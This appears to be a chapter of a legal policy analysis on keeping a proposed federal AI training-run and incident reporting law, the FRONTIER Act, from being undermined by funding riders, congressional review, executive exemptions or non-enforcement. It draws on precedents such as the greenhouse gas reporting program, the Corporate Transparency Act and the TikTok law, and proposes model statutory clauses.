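Both sides would lose something if Congress let that date pass, so both would have reason to negotiate. States could again require their own reports, which companies would dislike. Supporters of strong rules would lose the power to stop a dangerous model. Companies would also lose a protection, because section 8 bars the president and agencies from using any other means to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The date falls four months after the second GAO report. It is also three months before the fiscal year ends, so a renewal would be less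 likely to get caught in a shutdown fight.

Congress might still have to accept a sunset on the whole law to get it passed. In that case the period should be at least eight years, and the statute should state what survives. A general federal law already preserves penalties for violations that happened before a temporary statute expired, so a company could not escape a fine by waiting for the end date. Congress would have to add that developers must keep their records and that old filings stay confidential. Without the confidentiality provision, a competitor could request a list of every large training run that American companies had reported once the law expired.

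## Keeping the money and the rules through changes in Congress

Congress can stop a reporting law from working without repealing it, even if the law has no end date. It can deny the agency funding, forbid it to spend money on the law, or cancel the rules that fill in the details. Opponents may find any of these easier than repeal, because Congress has to pass spending bills every year and a Senate minority cannot filibuster a resolution that cancels a rule.

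### Permission to spend and money to spend

Congress funds most agencies in two steps. An authorization sets up a program and often names the sum that Congress may later provide. Even with a large authorization, an agency can't draw money from the Treasury until Congress passes an appropriation, usually in a yearly spending law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million for CAISI in each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029, to fund its own work and the draft's reporting and audit provisions. The appropriations committees could still have given CAISI $10 million or nothing.

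The FRONTIER Act does not specify a funding amount. This does less legal harm than it seems to, because the GAO has long held that a law giving an agency a task also authorizes money for it. Congress spends about half a trillion dollars a year on programs whose authorizations have expired. In practice, though, the omission would put the new office at a disadvantage when the appropriations committees divide a limited total, because competing programs each have a figure to point to.

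When Congress has not finished its yearly funding bills, it passes a stopgap law that continues the previous year's funding and normally forbids agencies to start anything new. If the president signed the FRONTIER Act in July 2027 and the fiscal year opened with a stopgap in October, the Commerce Department might have no money to open the office before its first rules came due. The Secretary could choose to move staff from other work.

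### How a rider works

An appropriations rider is a provision in a spending law that bars an agency from spending money on a specified activity. It does not change the underlying statute.

In 2011 law professors petitioned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make listed companies disclose their political spending. More than a million people commented, most of them in favor. In December 2015 Congress added a sentence to the yearly spending law that barred the SEC from using its money to finalize, issue or implement such a rule. The ban covered only that fiscal year, but Congress has kept renewing it. Congress renewed it even in 2022, when Democrats held both chambers and the White House, because a spending bill needed Republican votes in the Senate and Republicans wanted the ban.

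The SEC's fees on securities trades cover its whole budget, but they did not protect it from the rider, because Congress still decides each year how much the SEC may spend and on what. Officials take riders seriously because the GAO treats spending in breach of one as a violation of the Antideficiency Act, and a willful violation can bring up to two years in prison.

A rider against a compute reporting law could be as short as this:

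> None of the funds made available by this Act may be used to implement, administer or enforce section 4 of the FRONTIER Act.

One yearly bill funds both the Commerce Department and the Justice Department, so a one-sentence rider in it could stop the Under Secretary from reading reports and the Attorney General from suing over missing ones. Sending the reports to the Energy Department instead would have a small advantage, because opponents would need riders in two bills. Under either department, companies would still owe their reports after a rider passed, and a state attorney general who had already opted in could sue with state money.

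Narrower riders can do nearly as much damage. Since the late 1970s, Congress has barred the federal firearms agency from collecting gun dealers' sales records in one place. Dealers still have to keep the records, but agents tracing a gun must contact sellers one at a time. A similar rider could let the Under Secretary receive notices of training runs but forbid comparing them with the cluster reports.

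No statute can stop a later Congress from attaching conditions, called riders, to the money it provides. A drafter can only limit how much a rider stops. Duties that bind companies directly would continue. So would the GAO's work, because a separate bill funds it along with Congress's other offices. But the GAO also faces opposition in Congress. A House spending bill for 2026 would have cut its budget by almost half, though the final law did not.

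Congress's leaders are unlikely to add a hostile rider in the next two years. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and their allies want to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The president could still demand a rider as a condition of signing a spending bill, and riders tend to stay once they are in the text.

### The greenhouse gas reports

The federal program for reporting greenhouse gases began with a paragraph in the fiscal year 2008 spending law, which Congress passed in December 2007. The paragraph gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least $3.5 million to write a reporting rule covering all sectors of the economy. It set deadlines for the rule but placed no duty on any company. EPA finished the rule in October 2009, relying on its general power under the Clean Air Act to demand information.

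The weakness of that foundation became clear 16 years later, when EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) proposed to end reporting by 46 categories of facilities and suppliers after the 2024 reporting year. EPA concluded that no statute required it to collect the data outside the oil and gas sector. Administrator Lee Zeldin estimated that the change would save businesses up to $2.4 billion and said the program was "not directly related to a potential regulation", according to CBS News' *Trump administration plans to end EPA's greenhouse gas tracking program*.

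EPA has a point about the 2007 paragraph, which ordered the agency to write a rule but did not require it to keep the rule. Lawyers also presume that a provision in a yearly spending law lasts only for that year unless its wording clearly covers later years. EPA's narrow reading of its general power to collect information is harder to defend. Jenks and Dewey (2025), in *EPA Proposes to End Greenhouse Gas Reporting*, call the legal argument aggressive and warn that it would constrain the agency's power to collect such data if courts accepted it. They add that EPA dismissed the many ways other federal bodies, states and companies use the reports.

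The oil and gas reports had firmer support because in 2022 Congress wrote a charge on methane emissions into the Clean Air Act and based it on these reports. But in March 2025 Congress canceled EPA's rule for collecting the charge, and in July it postponed the charge itself, so that it would apply only to emissions reported for 2034 and later (Lucus, 2025, *EPA proposes to remove GHG reporting requirements for most facilities*). EPA then proposed to suspend the oil and gas reports until 2034 as well. If Congress justifies a report only by its use in some other program, officials can argue that the report should stop when the program does. A compute reporting law should therefore state its own purpose, such as giving the government early notice of large training runs.

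EPA has not finished the repeal, but it has not collected the 2025 reports either. It moved the deadline from 31 March to 30 October 2026, then on 14 October moved it again to 10 March 2027, this time without asking for comments. The National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026) reports that EPA said it needed time to consider more than 50,000 comments and that its electronic filing system was not ready. EPA has also lost nearly a quarter of its workforce since January 2025. Two environmental groups sued over the latest delay on 22 October.

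A rule still in force has produced no reports on a full year of emissions, partly because the government did not prepare its own filing system. The model clause on training-run notices would address that problem by sending filings to the GAO. Colorado, which had relied on EPA's system for its state program, instead wrote new forms and kept its October deadline.

The program's best protection may be the people who use its data. Some businesses asked EPA to keep all or part of the program. Kevin Cramer, a North Dakota Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, urged the agency to withdraw the proposal, citing investments in carbon capture and the competitiveness of American energy exports. Confidential notices of training runs would have fewer defenders, since nobody outside the government could use them. Publishing yearly totals would give investors and researchers some reason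 to defend the law.

A sponsor short of time may still want to attach an AI reporting duty to a spending bill, because those bills pass. The text should then either amend permanent law or apply "in fiscal year 2028 and each fiscal year thereafter", and it should place the duty on companies.

### Two ways to charge companies

Fees can replace some of the money that Congress might withhold. The June draft and the July bill treat them very differently.

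| | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized money | $100 million a year for three years | None |
| Who pays fees | Large developers and licensed verification organizations | Large developers |
| Costs that fees may cover | CAISI's work, the reporting duties and the audits | Registration only |
| Where the fees go | A separate Treasury account that CAISI can spend from without a yearly appropriation | Not stated |
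| End date | Three years after enactment | None |

The July U.S. House text requires the Under Secretary to charge a fee high enough "to offset the expenses of administering this subsection". The subsection covers only registration, so the Under Secretary could not use the fee to pay for reading incident reports, reviewing frameworks or licensing verification organizations. Keeping a list of perhaps ten companies might take two employees and a small database and cost around $600,000 a year, or $60,000 per company.

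The office might not even be able to add those registration fees to its budget. An old federal law requires officials to deposit money they receive into the general Treasury unless a statute lets them spend it, and the FRONTIER Act has no such provision.

The June draft is much better on this point but has two flaws. It lets CAISI set fees high enough to recover the cost of the reporting duties, but the list of functions CAISI can spend the fees on does not mention incident reports. The section that creates CAISI and contains the fee account also ends three years after enactment, while the reporting duties are in another section with no end date. From the fourth year, companies would have to send incident reports to a director whose office had no basis in statute. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* mentions the three-year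 limit on preemption but not the one on CAISI, so some members may not have noticed it.

### The consumer bureau's guaranteed money

Congress tried harder to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Under the 2010 law that created it, the director asks the Federal Reserve for the amount the bureau reasonably needs, up to a cap, and the Federal Reserve transfers it without involving the appropriations committees. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement 7–2 in 2024, reasoning that the Constitution requires only a law that identifies a source of public money and the purposes for spending it.

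But the arrangement works only if the director is willing to request the money. In January 2018 Mick Mulvaney, the acting director, requested no money for one quarter and ran the bureau on its reserves. In February 2025 another acting director, Russell Vought, declined to request the next transfer.

Congress then lowered the cap in July 2025, from 12% to 6.5% of an inflation-adjusted figure for the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. That cut the bureau's maximum annual draw from about $823 million to about $446 million. Republicans used a budget reconciliation bill, which a Senate minority cannot filibuster. Senate Republicans had first proposed a cap of zero, but the Senate parliamentarian advised that it broke the rules for such bills.

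In November 2025 the Justice Department argued that the bureau could not lawfully receive any money from the Federal Reserve at the time. The 2010 law lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the department's lawyers read to mean profits, and the Federal Reserve had been losing money since 2022. A federal judge rejected that interpretation on 30 December, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million.

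An AI reporting office would need a statute that leaves less to an appointee. The statute should state the amount and require the transfer on a fixed date without a request. The money should come from the general Treasury, so that nobody can argue about whether there are profits to draw on. Congress could still cut the funding through reconciliation, but it is much less likely to remove the reporting duty that way, because Senate rules generally keep provisions with no real effect on the budget out of reconciliation bills.

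### When a president withholds the money

A president can also withhold money that Congress has provided, which is called impoundment. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the president may ask Congress to cancel an appropriation and may hold the money for 45 days of congressional session while it decides. If Congress does not agree, the agency must release the money. Congress can approve the request by simple majorities, as it did in July 2025 when it canceled about $9 billion for foreign aid and public broadcasting.

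In late August 2025, Trump asked to cancel another $4.9 billion of foreign aid with less than 45 days left in the fiscal year. One-year appropriations expire when the fiscal year ends, so he could block the spending by waiting, whatever Congress decided. The GAO considers this tactic illegal. Aid groups sued, but in September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding the money during the case because it thought the 1974 act probably prevented private groups from suing in this way.

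Money that stays available until the agency spends it cannot expire during such a delay, and the June draft used that wording. But the wording does not require the agency to spend the money. An Under Secretary could leave the account untouched for years, and the GAO, which can sue under the 1974 act, might be the only party able to challenge that.

These cases suggest a funding clause for a reporting law:

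> (a) There is appropriated to the Office of AI Security, out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated, $30,000,000 on the date of enactment of this Act and on each anniversary of that date, to remain available until expended. The Secretary of the Treasury shall transfer each amount within 10 days, without a request from any officer. (b) Each year the Under Secretary shall collect the same total from large frontier developers, in proportion to their AI-related development expenditures, and deposit it in the Treasury. (c) No duty of a developer or operator under this Act depends on the availability of funds to any agency.

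The sum is a guess based on 60 staff at $300,000 each, including overheads, plus $12 million for secure systems and outside experts. Subsection (a) gives the office money on its first day, which solves the problem of stopgap laws and would keep staff at work during a government shutdown. The shutdown that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days. A company that reported a theft of model weights to an unfunded office on the second day might have waited six weeks for a reply.

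Subsection (b) separates the fee from the budget, so the office would not run short if a company paid late or sued over its bill. If ten companies shared the cost equally, each would pay $3 million. That is 0.9% of the minimum annual AI spending for a large developer under the bill's test, and a tiny fraction of what the leaders spend. Charging in proportion to spending would shift most of the cost to the leaders.

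Members of the appropriations committees would object that an office with permanent funding has less reason to answer their questions. The complaint is fair, and critics of the CFPB have made it since 2010. As a compromise, the law could guarantee about $5 million a year for receiving, storing and comparing reports, and let Congress vote each year on the rest.

### How Congress cancels a rule

The procedure in the Congressional Review Act has six steps:

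1. The agency sends its final rule to the House, the Senate and the GAO. The rule cannot take effect before then.
2. Members have 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a resolution of disapproval. The Act fixes its wording, which is one sentence long and cancels the whole rule.
3. The Senate has 60 of its session days to use the fast track. After 20 days, 30 senators can pull the resolution out of committee. Senators then debate it for ten hours at most and pass it by simple majority.
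4. If the agency submitted the rule during the last 60 working days of a yearly session, the whole period starts again on the 15th working day of the next session, even if an election has changed the majority.
5. The president signs the resolution or vetoes it. A signed resolution makes the rule void, as if it had never taken effect.
6. The agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same" form, or issue a new one like it, unless a later law specifically allows it.

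A president rarely signs a resolution canceling a rule from his own agencies, so the Congressional Review Act matters most just after the presidency changes parties. Congress used it to cancel one rule in the Act's first 20 years, 16 in 2017 and 2018 combined, three in 2021, and 16 in the first half of 2025.

The limits on the procedure depend on the majority's willingness to respect them. If an agency never submits a document that counts as a rule, the review period does not begin. In 2018 Congress canceled a five-year-old CFPB bulletin on car loans, which the bureau had not submitted because it considered the bulletin mere guidance. In 2025 the Senate used the fast track against permissions for California's vehicle emission standards, although the GAO had advised that the permissions were not rules. An AI office should therefore submit every form, manual and guidance note on the day it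 issues them, which takes little work and starts the review period.

### Fourteen years to the first report

The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to write a rule making listed oil, gas and mining companies disclose what they pay governments for each project. Supporters hoped that citizens of resource-rich countries could use the figures to trace money that officials had stolen. The SEC issued a rule in 2012, but a federal judge threw it out in 2013 because the SEC had misread the Act. After the charity Oxfam sued over the delay in replacing it, the SEC issued a second version in June 2016.

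That version reached Congress late enough that it could still be cancelled in 2017. The House voted to cancel it on 1 February and the Senate on 3 February, by 52 votes to 47. Trump signed the resolution on 14 February, and companies never filed a report under the rule.

The 2010 statute still required the SEC to write the rule, but the Congressional Review Act barred it from writing the same one again. The SEC did not adopt a third version until December 2020, when the commissioners approved it by three votes to two.

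| | 2016 rule | 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a project | Work under a single contract, license or lease | All work of one type on one resource in the same state or province |
| Smallest payment to report | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Deadline after the company's fiscal year | 150 days | 270 days |
| Smaller and recently listed companies | Covered | Mostly exempt |
| Foreign law forbids disclosure | Company may ask for an exemption | Exempt if it meets set conditions |
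| Liability to investors for false figures | Stricter, because companies "file" the report | Weaker, because they only "furnish" it |

The change in the first row was the most harmful. Under the 2016 rule, a villager living beside one oil field could have found the payments for that field, but the 2020 rule lets a company with four fields in the same province report them as a single figure. But the SEC had to show that its new rule differed enough from the canceled one, and each concession to the industry helped it do that. Nobody knows how different the new rule had to be, because the Act bars courts from reviewing such questions and they have mostly complied.

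The first reports under the 2020 rule were due in September 2024, 14 years after Congress passed the law. Large European oil companies had been publishing similar figures under EU and British rules since about 2016, which undercuts the claim that disclosure was unworkable.

Congress had directed the SEC to write a rule, and oil companies had no duty to report until the SEC finished it. Canceling the rule therefore removed that duty. If the statute itself had required each company to report payments above $100,000, broken down by contract, the 2017 resolution could have removed only the SEC's details about format.

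### A law signed in July 2027

The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue three sets of rules. Suppose Congress adds the model clause on training runs and the president signs the bill on 1 July 2027.

| Date | What happens | Exposure to the Congressional Review Act |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2027 | Companies start filing notices of training runs | None, because the duty is in the statute |
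| 28 December 2027 | The three sets of rules are due | Open to review during the 2028 session |
| June to August 2028 | The probable cutoff for carryover | A rule submitted later is open to review in 2029 |
| 7 November 2028 | Election | |
| 20 January 2029 | A new president takes office | |
| Early February 2029 | The new review period opens for carried-over rules | A simple majority and the new president can cancel them |
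| About May 2029 | The Senate fast track closes | Repeal now takes a new rule or a new law |

Nobody can compute the cutoff in advance because it depends on how many days each chamber works in late 2028. It fell in June in 2016 and in August in both 2020 and 2024. Rules issued on time, in December 2027, would get a second review period early in 2028. That would pose little risk, because the Democratic majorities would not want to cancel strong rules and Trump would be unlikely to sign a resolution against his own department's work. By the summer of 2028, Congress could no longer use the fast track to cancel them.

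The rules could easily be late, though. BIS took 317 days from Biden's order to publish its proposal. At the same speed, the Under Secretary would publish proposals in mid-May 2028. With 30 days for comments and three months to answer them, the final rules would reach Congress in September, probably after the cutoff.

An Under Secretary who disliked the law could cause this on purpose by working slowly. Missing the deadline by eight or nine months would be enough. The sponsors can reduce the risk by requiring proposals within 60 days of enactment, which would give the public and Congress early warning of a delay.

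The Act can help supporters of reporting too. If the department issued weak rules in October 2028, a Congress and president who favored the law could cancel them in the spring of 2029. In 2021 Democrats used the Act this way to cancel an EPA rule that had loosened methane limits, which restored the stricter earlier limits. But if the weak reporting rules were the first ones issued, there would be no earlier rules to restore, and the Act's bar on similar rules might limit what a better Under Secretary could write next. Amending the weak rules through the ordinary process would usually be safer.

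### What a resolution can reach

Congress can use the fast track only to overturn what an agency has written. To remove a duty in the statute, it has to pass an ordinary bill.

Most of the reporting requirements in the FRONTIER Act are in the statute, including the deployment reports, frameworks, yearly audits and incident reports, so they would remain if Congress canceled a rule. The fines are in the statute as well. If Congress canceled the rule on frameworks, it would remove only the minimum requirements that the Under Secretary had added.

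A few parts of the law depend on rules that Congress could cancel. The largest is the independent assessment, which cannot start without a licensing rule. If Congress canceled that rule, the Under Secretary would be in the same position as the SEC in 2017, required to write a rule but barred from writing one similar to the canceled rule. If Congress canceled the optional rules on how state attorneys general opt in, they would have no way to join the system. Congress could also cancel an increase in the compute threshold, which would bring the companies it had exempted back under the law.

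Congress could limit the damage in advance:

> (a) If Congress disapproves a regulation under this Act, each person shall continue to comply with the duties stated in this Act. (b) Section 801(b)(2) of title 5, United States Code, does not apply to regulations under this Act. (c) The Under Secretary shall issue the regulations required by subsections (b), (c) and (d) of section 3 as separate rules.

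Subsection (a) stops a company from arguing that canceling a rule also cancels the underlying duty. Subsection (b) removes the bar on similar rules, so a later Under Secretary could reissue a canceled licensing rule after another round of comments. Subsection (b) should hold up because the Congressional Review Act fixes the text of the resolution, which therefore can't include a sentence restoring the bar. Subsection (c) matters because a resolution cancels a whole rule. If the Under Secretary put all three subjects into one rule, opponents who objected only to the licensing of assessors would also remove the framework requirements.

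Exempting the law's rules from the Act altogether would protect them less than a sponsor might expect. Each chamber controls its own procedure, and a Senate majority that ignored the GAO's advice in 2025 could vote to ignore an exemption. Members who want to keep the power to cancel rules would also resist a full exemption much more than subsection (b), which preserves that power and removes only its permanent effect.

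## Protecting the duty from a hostile administration

A president can also weaken a reporting law without Congress. He cannot revoke a statute by order, the way Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, but he controls the officials who grant exemptions, write rules and bring cases. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has kept two federal statutes from working as Congress wrote them, one by using an exemption clause and the other by promising not to enforce it.

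### The company-ownership reports

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act over Trump's veto in January 2021, as part of a defense bill. To stop criminals from hiding money behind shell companies, the Act required most small American companies to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, who owned or controlled them. FinCEN's rule took effect on 1 January 2024 and gave existing companies one year to file.

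Opponents sued, and on 3 December 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked the Act nationwide. The Supreme Court lifted that order on 23 January 2025. A second Texas judge, who had issued a similar order, suspended it on 18 February at the government's request. FinCEN then set a new deadline of 21 March for most companies. But on 2 March, with no nationwide order still in force, the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against American citizens or domestic companies.

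The Act gave the Treasury a way to make this permanent. The Treasury Secretary may exempt any "class of entities" by regulation after finding that reports from them would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to investigators. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing. The president can dismiss all three officials, which weakens the safeguard Congress presumably intended.

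FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) used this power to exempt every company formed in the United States. Sidley (2025) reported that FinCEN applied the exemption on 21 March, before publishing it, and promised not to fine domestic companies. The change cut the number of companies required to report from about 32 million to about 20,000, all of them foreign, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*.

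The Secretary based the exemption mainly on the burden to small businesses, and also cited the change of president and an executive order on deregulation. FinCEN estimated that companies would save about 91.5 million hours and $9 billion a year. It acknowledged that the exemption could make illicit finance easier and that it had not yet done the analysis needed to value the lost reports. A similar argument about burden would be much weaker against a duty to give notice of training runs, because BIS estimated the total burden of its 2024 proposal at 5,000 hours a year.

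Companies that had obeyed the law early did worse than those that had waited. FinCEN estimated that businesses had already borne about 40% of the first year's costs, roughly $9 billion. An AI developer that remembered this would have a reason to delay its first report under a new law.

In December 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the Act, but it still applied to almost no one. The Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and said it would delete what Americans had already reported. Secretary Scott Bessent called the rule "a victory for common sense and American small businesses" (U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026)). The rule took effect on 14 August, the day FinCEN published it (FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision* (2026)).

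On 27 October the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. They argue that FinCEN rewrote the Act by exempting nearly everyone Congress meant to cover, and they want the court to stop the deletion of reports already collected. Nobody outside the Treasury seems to know whether the deletion has begun. A later administration could withdraw the exemption, but it would have to collect any deleted reports again.

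### The TikTok law

A 2024 law barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. The law passed with wide majorities from both parties (Fortune, 2026). The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously on 17 January 2025, two days before it took effect. The president could grant one 90-day extension if he certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced.

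Trump instead ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and kept renewing the order.

| Date | What happened | End of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 18–19 January 2025 | TikTok goes offline for 14 hours as the law takes effect | |
| 20 January 2025 | First order, for 75 days | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | Second order, for 75 days | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | Third order, for 90 days | 17 September 2025 |
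| 16 September 2025 | Fourth order | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | Fifth order, which approves a sale and allows 120 days to complete it | 23 January 2026 |
| 22 January 2026 | The sale closes | |

Even with the extension, the law's deadline would have been 19 April 2025, about nine months before the sale. During that time, companies such as Apple and Google risked fines of up to $5,000 per user, or $850 billion for the 170 million American users TikTok said it had. The companies relied on letters in which the Attorney General wrote that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" its claims against them.

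The letters worked because only the Attorney General could enforce the law. Congress had written that the Attorney General "shall" investigate possible violations and pursue those she found, but no court appears to have ruled on whether the pauses in enforcement were legal.

The new owners of TikTok's American business include Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi, which together hold 45%, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). ByteDance kept just under 20%, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok US Deal Closes After Years Of Regulatory Uncertainty*. The law treats an app as foreign-controlled at 20%. It also forbids an operational relationship between ByteDance and the American business (ABC News' *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (2026)). Yet a company that ByteDance controls will still run TikTok's American advertising and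 online shopping, according to the California broadcaster KION. The president had the power to decide whether the sale met the law's terms, and he decided that it did.

### Repealing a rule

An agency that repeals a rule must examine the relevant evidence and give a reasoned explanation that connects it to the decision. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had canceled a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts, because carmakers planned to install belts that owners could easily detach. The Supreme Court held that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags.

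The test is not very demanding. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Court held that an agency does not have to show that its new policy is better than the old one. The agency must acknowledge the change, and explain it more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or disrupts the plans of people who relied on the old rule. An agency that loses in court can also try again with better reasons.

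FinCEN skipped advance public comment under an exception for "good cause", arguing that it could not consult the public before the 21 March deadline. But FinCEN had set that deadline itself a month earlier, and it noted in the same document that the Act let it extend the deadline to January 2026. It also promised a final rule within the year but did not issue it until August 2026.

Section 3(a) of the FRONTIER Act would leave the same exception open, because it requires only that the Under Secretary follow the ordinary rulemaking law. One sentence would close it:

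> The good cause exception in section 553(b)(B) of title 5, United States Code, does not apply to a regulation that narrows or postpones a duty under this Act or exempts any person from such a duty.

### Exemptions and waivers

Courts may strike down an exemption so broad that it leaves little of the law in force. The closest precedent is *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), which also concerned a filing duty. The Communications Act of 1934 required phone companies to file their rates with the Federal Communications Commission but let the commission "modify" the requirement. The commission made filing optional for every long-distance company except AT&T, and the Supreme Court rejected this because a power to modify covers only moderate changes.

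The states suing FinCEN have a harder case, because the Corporate Transparency Act expressly allows exemptions for whole classes. Their best argument is probably that the exempted class includes nearly every company the law covers, and that Congress would not have listed 23 narrow exemptions if the Secretary could exempt everyone. A drafter should set the limits of the exemption power in the statute instead of leaving them to a judge.

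The FRONTIER Act has no general exemption clause, which is a real strength. It does let a developer postpone the public report on a model that it releases under confidentiality terms "for reasons of security or national security". The developer must still send the report to the Under Secretary, but nobody has to approve the developer's reasons. An administration that wanted the public to know less could encourage companies to use this clause freely. If Congress decides that some exemption power is necessary, it should allow only this much:

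> (a) The Secretary may excuse one named developer from one filing for up to 90 days, after finding in writing that the filing itself would endanger national security. The Secretary shall send the finding to Congress before the excuse takes effect. (b) No officer may exempt a class of persons from a duty under this Act, or waive or suspend a duty in any way that this Act does not expressly allow.

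### Promises not to enforce

An agency that keeps the rules but stops enforcing them is much harder to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the drugs used in lethal injections, and it refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals, because agencies have to choose how to spend limited staff and money. Congress can overcome the presumption by giving the agency clear instructions on when to act. The Court did not decide whether courts can review a general policy so extreme that the agency abandons its duties under the statute.

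Challengers rarely win on that last ground. In 1973, before *Heckler*, a federal appeals court did order the government to act against segregated schools it was still funding. But in *United States v. Texas* (2023), two states challenged guidelines under which officials would arrest fewer immigrants than the statute seemed to require. The Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the states had no standing to sue, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy.

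So "the Attorney General shall enforce this Act" is worth writing but gives little protection, as the TikTok law showed. Congress can do more by controlling what a promise not to enforce means for the company:

> (a) A statement that the Government will not enforce a duty under this Act does not end the duty. (b) A person that relied in good faith on such a written statement owes no penalty for the period of reliance, but shall keep all records needed for each overdue report and shall file the report within 30 days after the statement ends or a State requests the report in writing. (c) No officer may release a claim under this Act except in a court-approved settlement. (d) The time limit for bringing a case does not run while a statement described in subsection (a) is in effect.

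Subsection (b) exists because constitutional due process limits punishment for conduct that officials said was allowed. A law that fined companies for trusting the Attorney General would probably fail in court, and it would be unfair. The subsection removes the fine but still requires the report, so after a suspension the government still gets the information, but later.

Subsection (c) would have prevented the letters to Apple and Google. Congress has required court approval of some antitrust settlements since 1974, but the Justice Department would argue that the president alone decides whether to drop a claim before a case is filed. Congress also cannot stop a president from pardoning an executive who committed a crime under the law.

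### Missed deadlines and empty offices

An agency that fails to write a required rule is easier to sue. The Administrative Procedure Act lets a court compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited such suits to specific actions that the law requires. The FRONTIER Act's three rules due within 180 days meet that test, but its optional rules on how state attorneys general opt in do not.

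Even a winning suit can take years. In 2010 Congress required lenders to report data on their loans to small businesses, under rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would write. In 2011 the bureau told lenders they did not have to report until it wrote the rules. A coalition of community groups sued in 2019, and the bureau finished the rule in 2023. By late 2025 it had postponed the first deadline and proposed a further delay to 2028.

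Congress used a better method in 1984, when it doubted that the Environmental Protection Agency would regulate hazardous waste on time. It banned companies from disposing of untreated wastes on land after set dates unless the agency had issued treatment standards. Industry needed the standards, so it had reason to want the agency to finish. The agency met the last main deadline in May 1990.

The FRONTIER Act gives companies the opposite incentive, because a late rule often means a lighter duty. A default would reverse it:

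> If a regulation that this Act requires is not in effect on its due date, the standards in the Schedule apply in its place. They also apply if the Under Secretary repeals the regulation or a court sets it aside.

For the framework rules, the schedule could adopt a specific edition of an existing standard, such as the risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. The edition should be fixed, because letting a private body or agency update the default later would raise the delegation problem again. The defaults should require slightly more than a sensible agency would, so that companies press for a rule to replace them. An Under Secretary could not then weaken the law by repealing the rule, because the stricter defaults would return.

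Staff cuts are harder to challenge than missed deadlines. In July 2025 the Supreme Court, without giving reasons, let the Education Department dismiss nearly 1,400 employees while a lawsuit over the cuts continued. Judges are reluctant to supervise how an agency runs a whole program, and *Norton* supports that reluctance.

Congress can set a minimum number of staff, but it cannot make an agency fill the posts. For several years its spending laws required at least 21,370 Border Patrol agents, but the agency could not hire fast enough to reach that number. A better approach is to give the office small tasks that a court can easily check, such as acknowledging every notice within five working days. If nobody is left to send the acknowledgments, a plaintiff can point to a specific legal duty the office has failed to perform.

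### Who can sue

A right to sue doesn't help a plaintiff who lacks standing, and the Supreme Court has made standing especially hard to establish in cases about missing reports. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a Chicago steel company had failed for years to file required reports on its toxic chemicals. It filed them after an environmental group gave notice that it would sue. The Court held that the group lacked standing because fines for the late reports would go to the Treasury and not remedy any injury to the group.

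In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court added that Congress cannot create standing just by passing a law that lets people sue. The credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals, but only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could recover damages for that error.

Voters did have standing in *FEC v. Akins* (1998), where they sued for campaign finance records that they said a lobbying group should have published. Confidential notices of training runs give the public no right to information, so Congress should create a modest one:

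> (a) Within 30 days after each calendar quarter, the Under Secretary shall publish the number of notices received. One year later, the Under Secretary shall publish the names of the developers that filed them. (b) The Under Secretary shall give a State attorney general, on request, a copy of any notice filed by a developer that does business in that State. (c) A person injured by a violation of this section may sue to compel compliance.

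A researcher who used the published figures could probably sue if the government stopped publishing them. *TransUnion* makes this less certain than it was in 1998, because the Supreme Court said that people deprived of information must also show that the loss harmed them in some way.

A state would have a stronger case, because it would have lost documents the law entitled it to receive. The states suing FinCEN are in a similar position, because the Act lets state investigators search the company-ownership database with a court's authorization, even though the database was never public. Subsection (b) would also give a state evidence for its own suit against a developer, which the penalty provisions allow.

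Rival companies might also sue. A developer that files notices could argue that the agency is giving an advantage to a competitor that doesn't file, although the cost of a short notice is a small injury. But companies would rarely want to draw the agency's attention to their industry.

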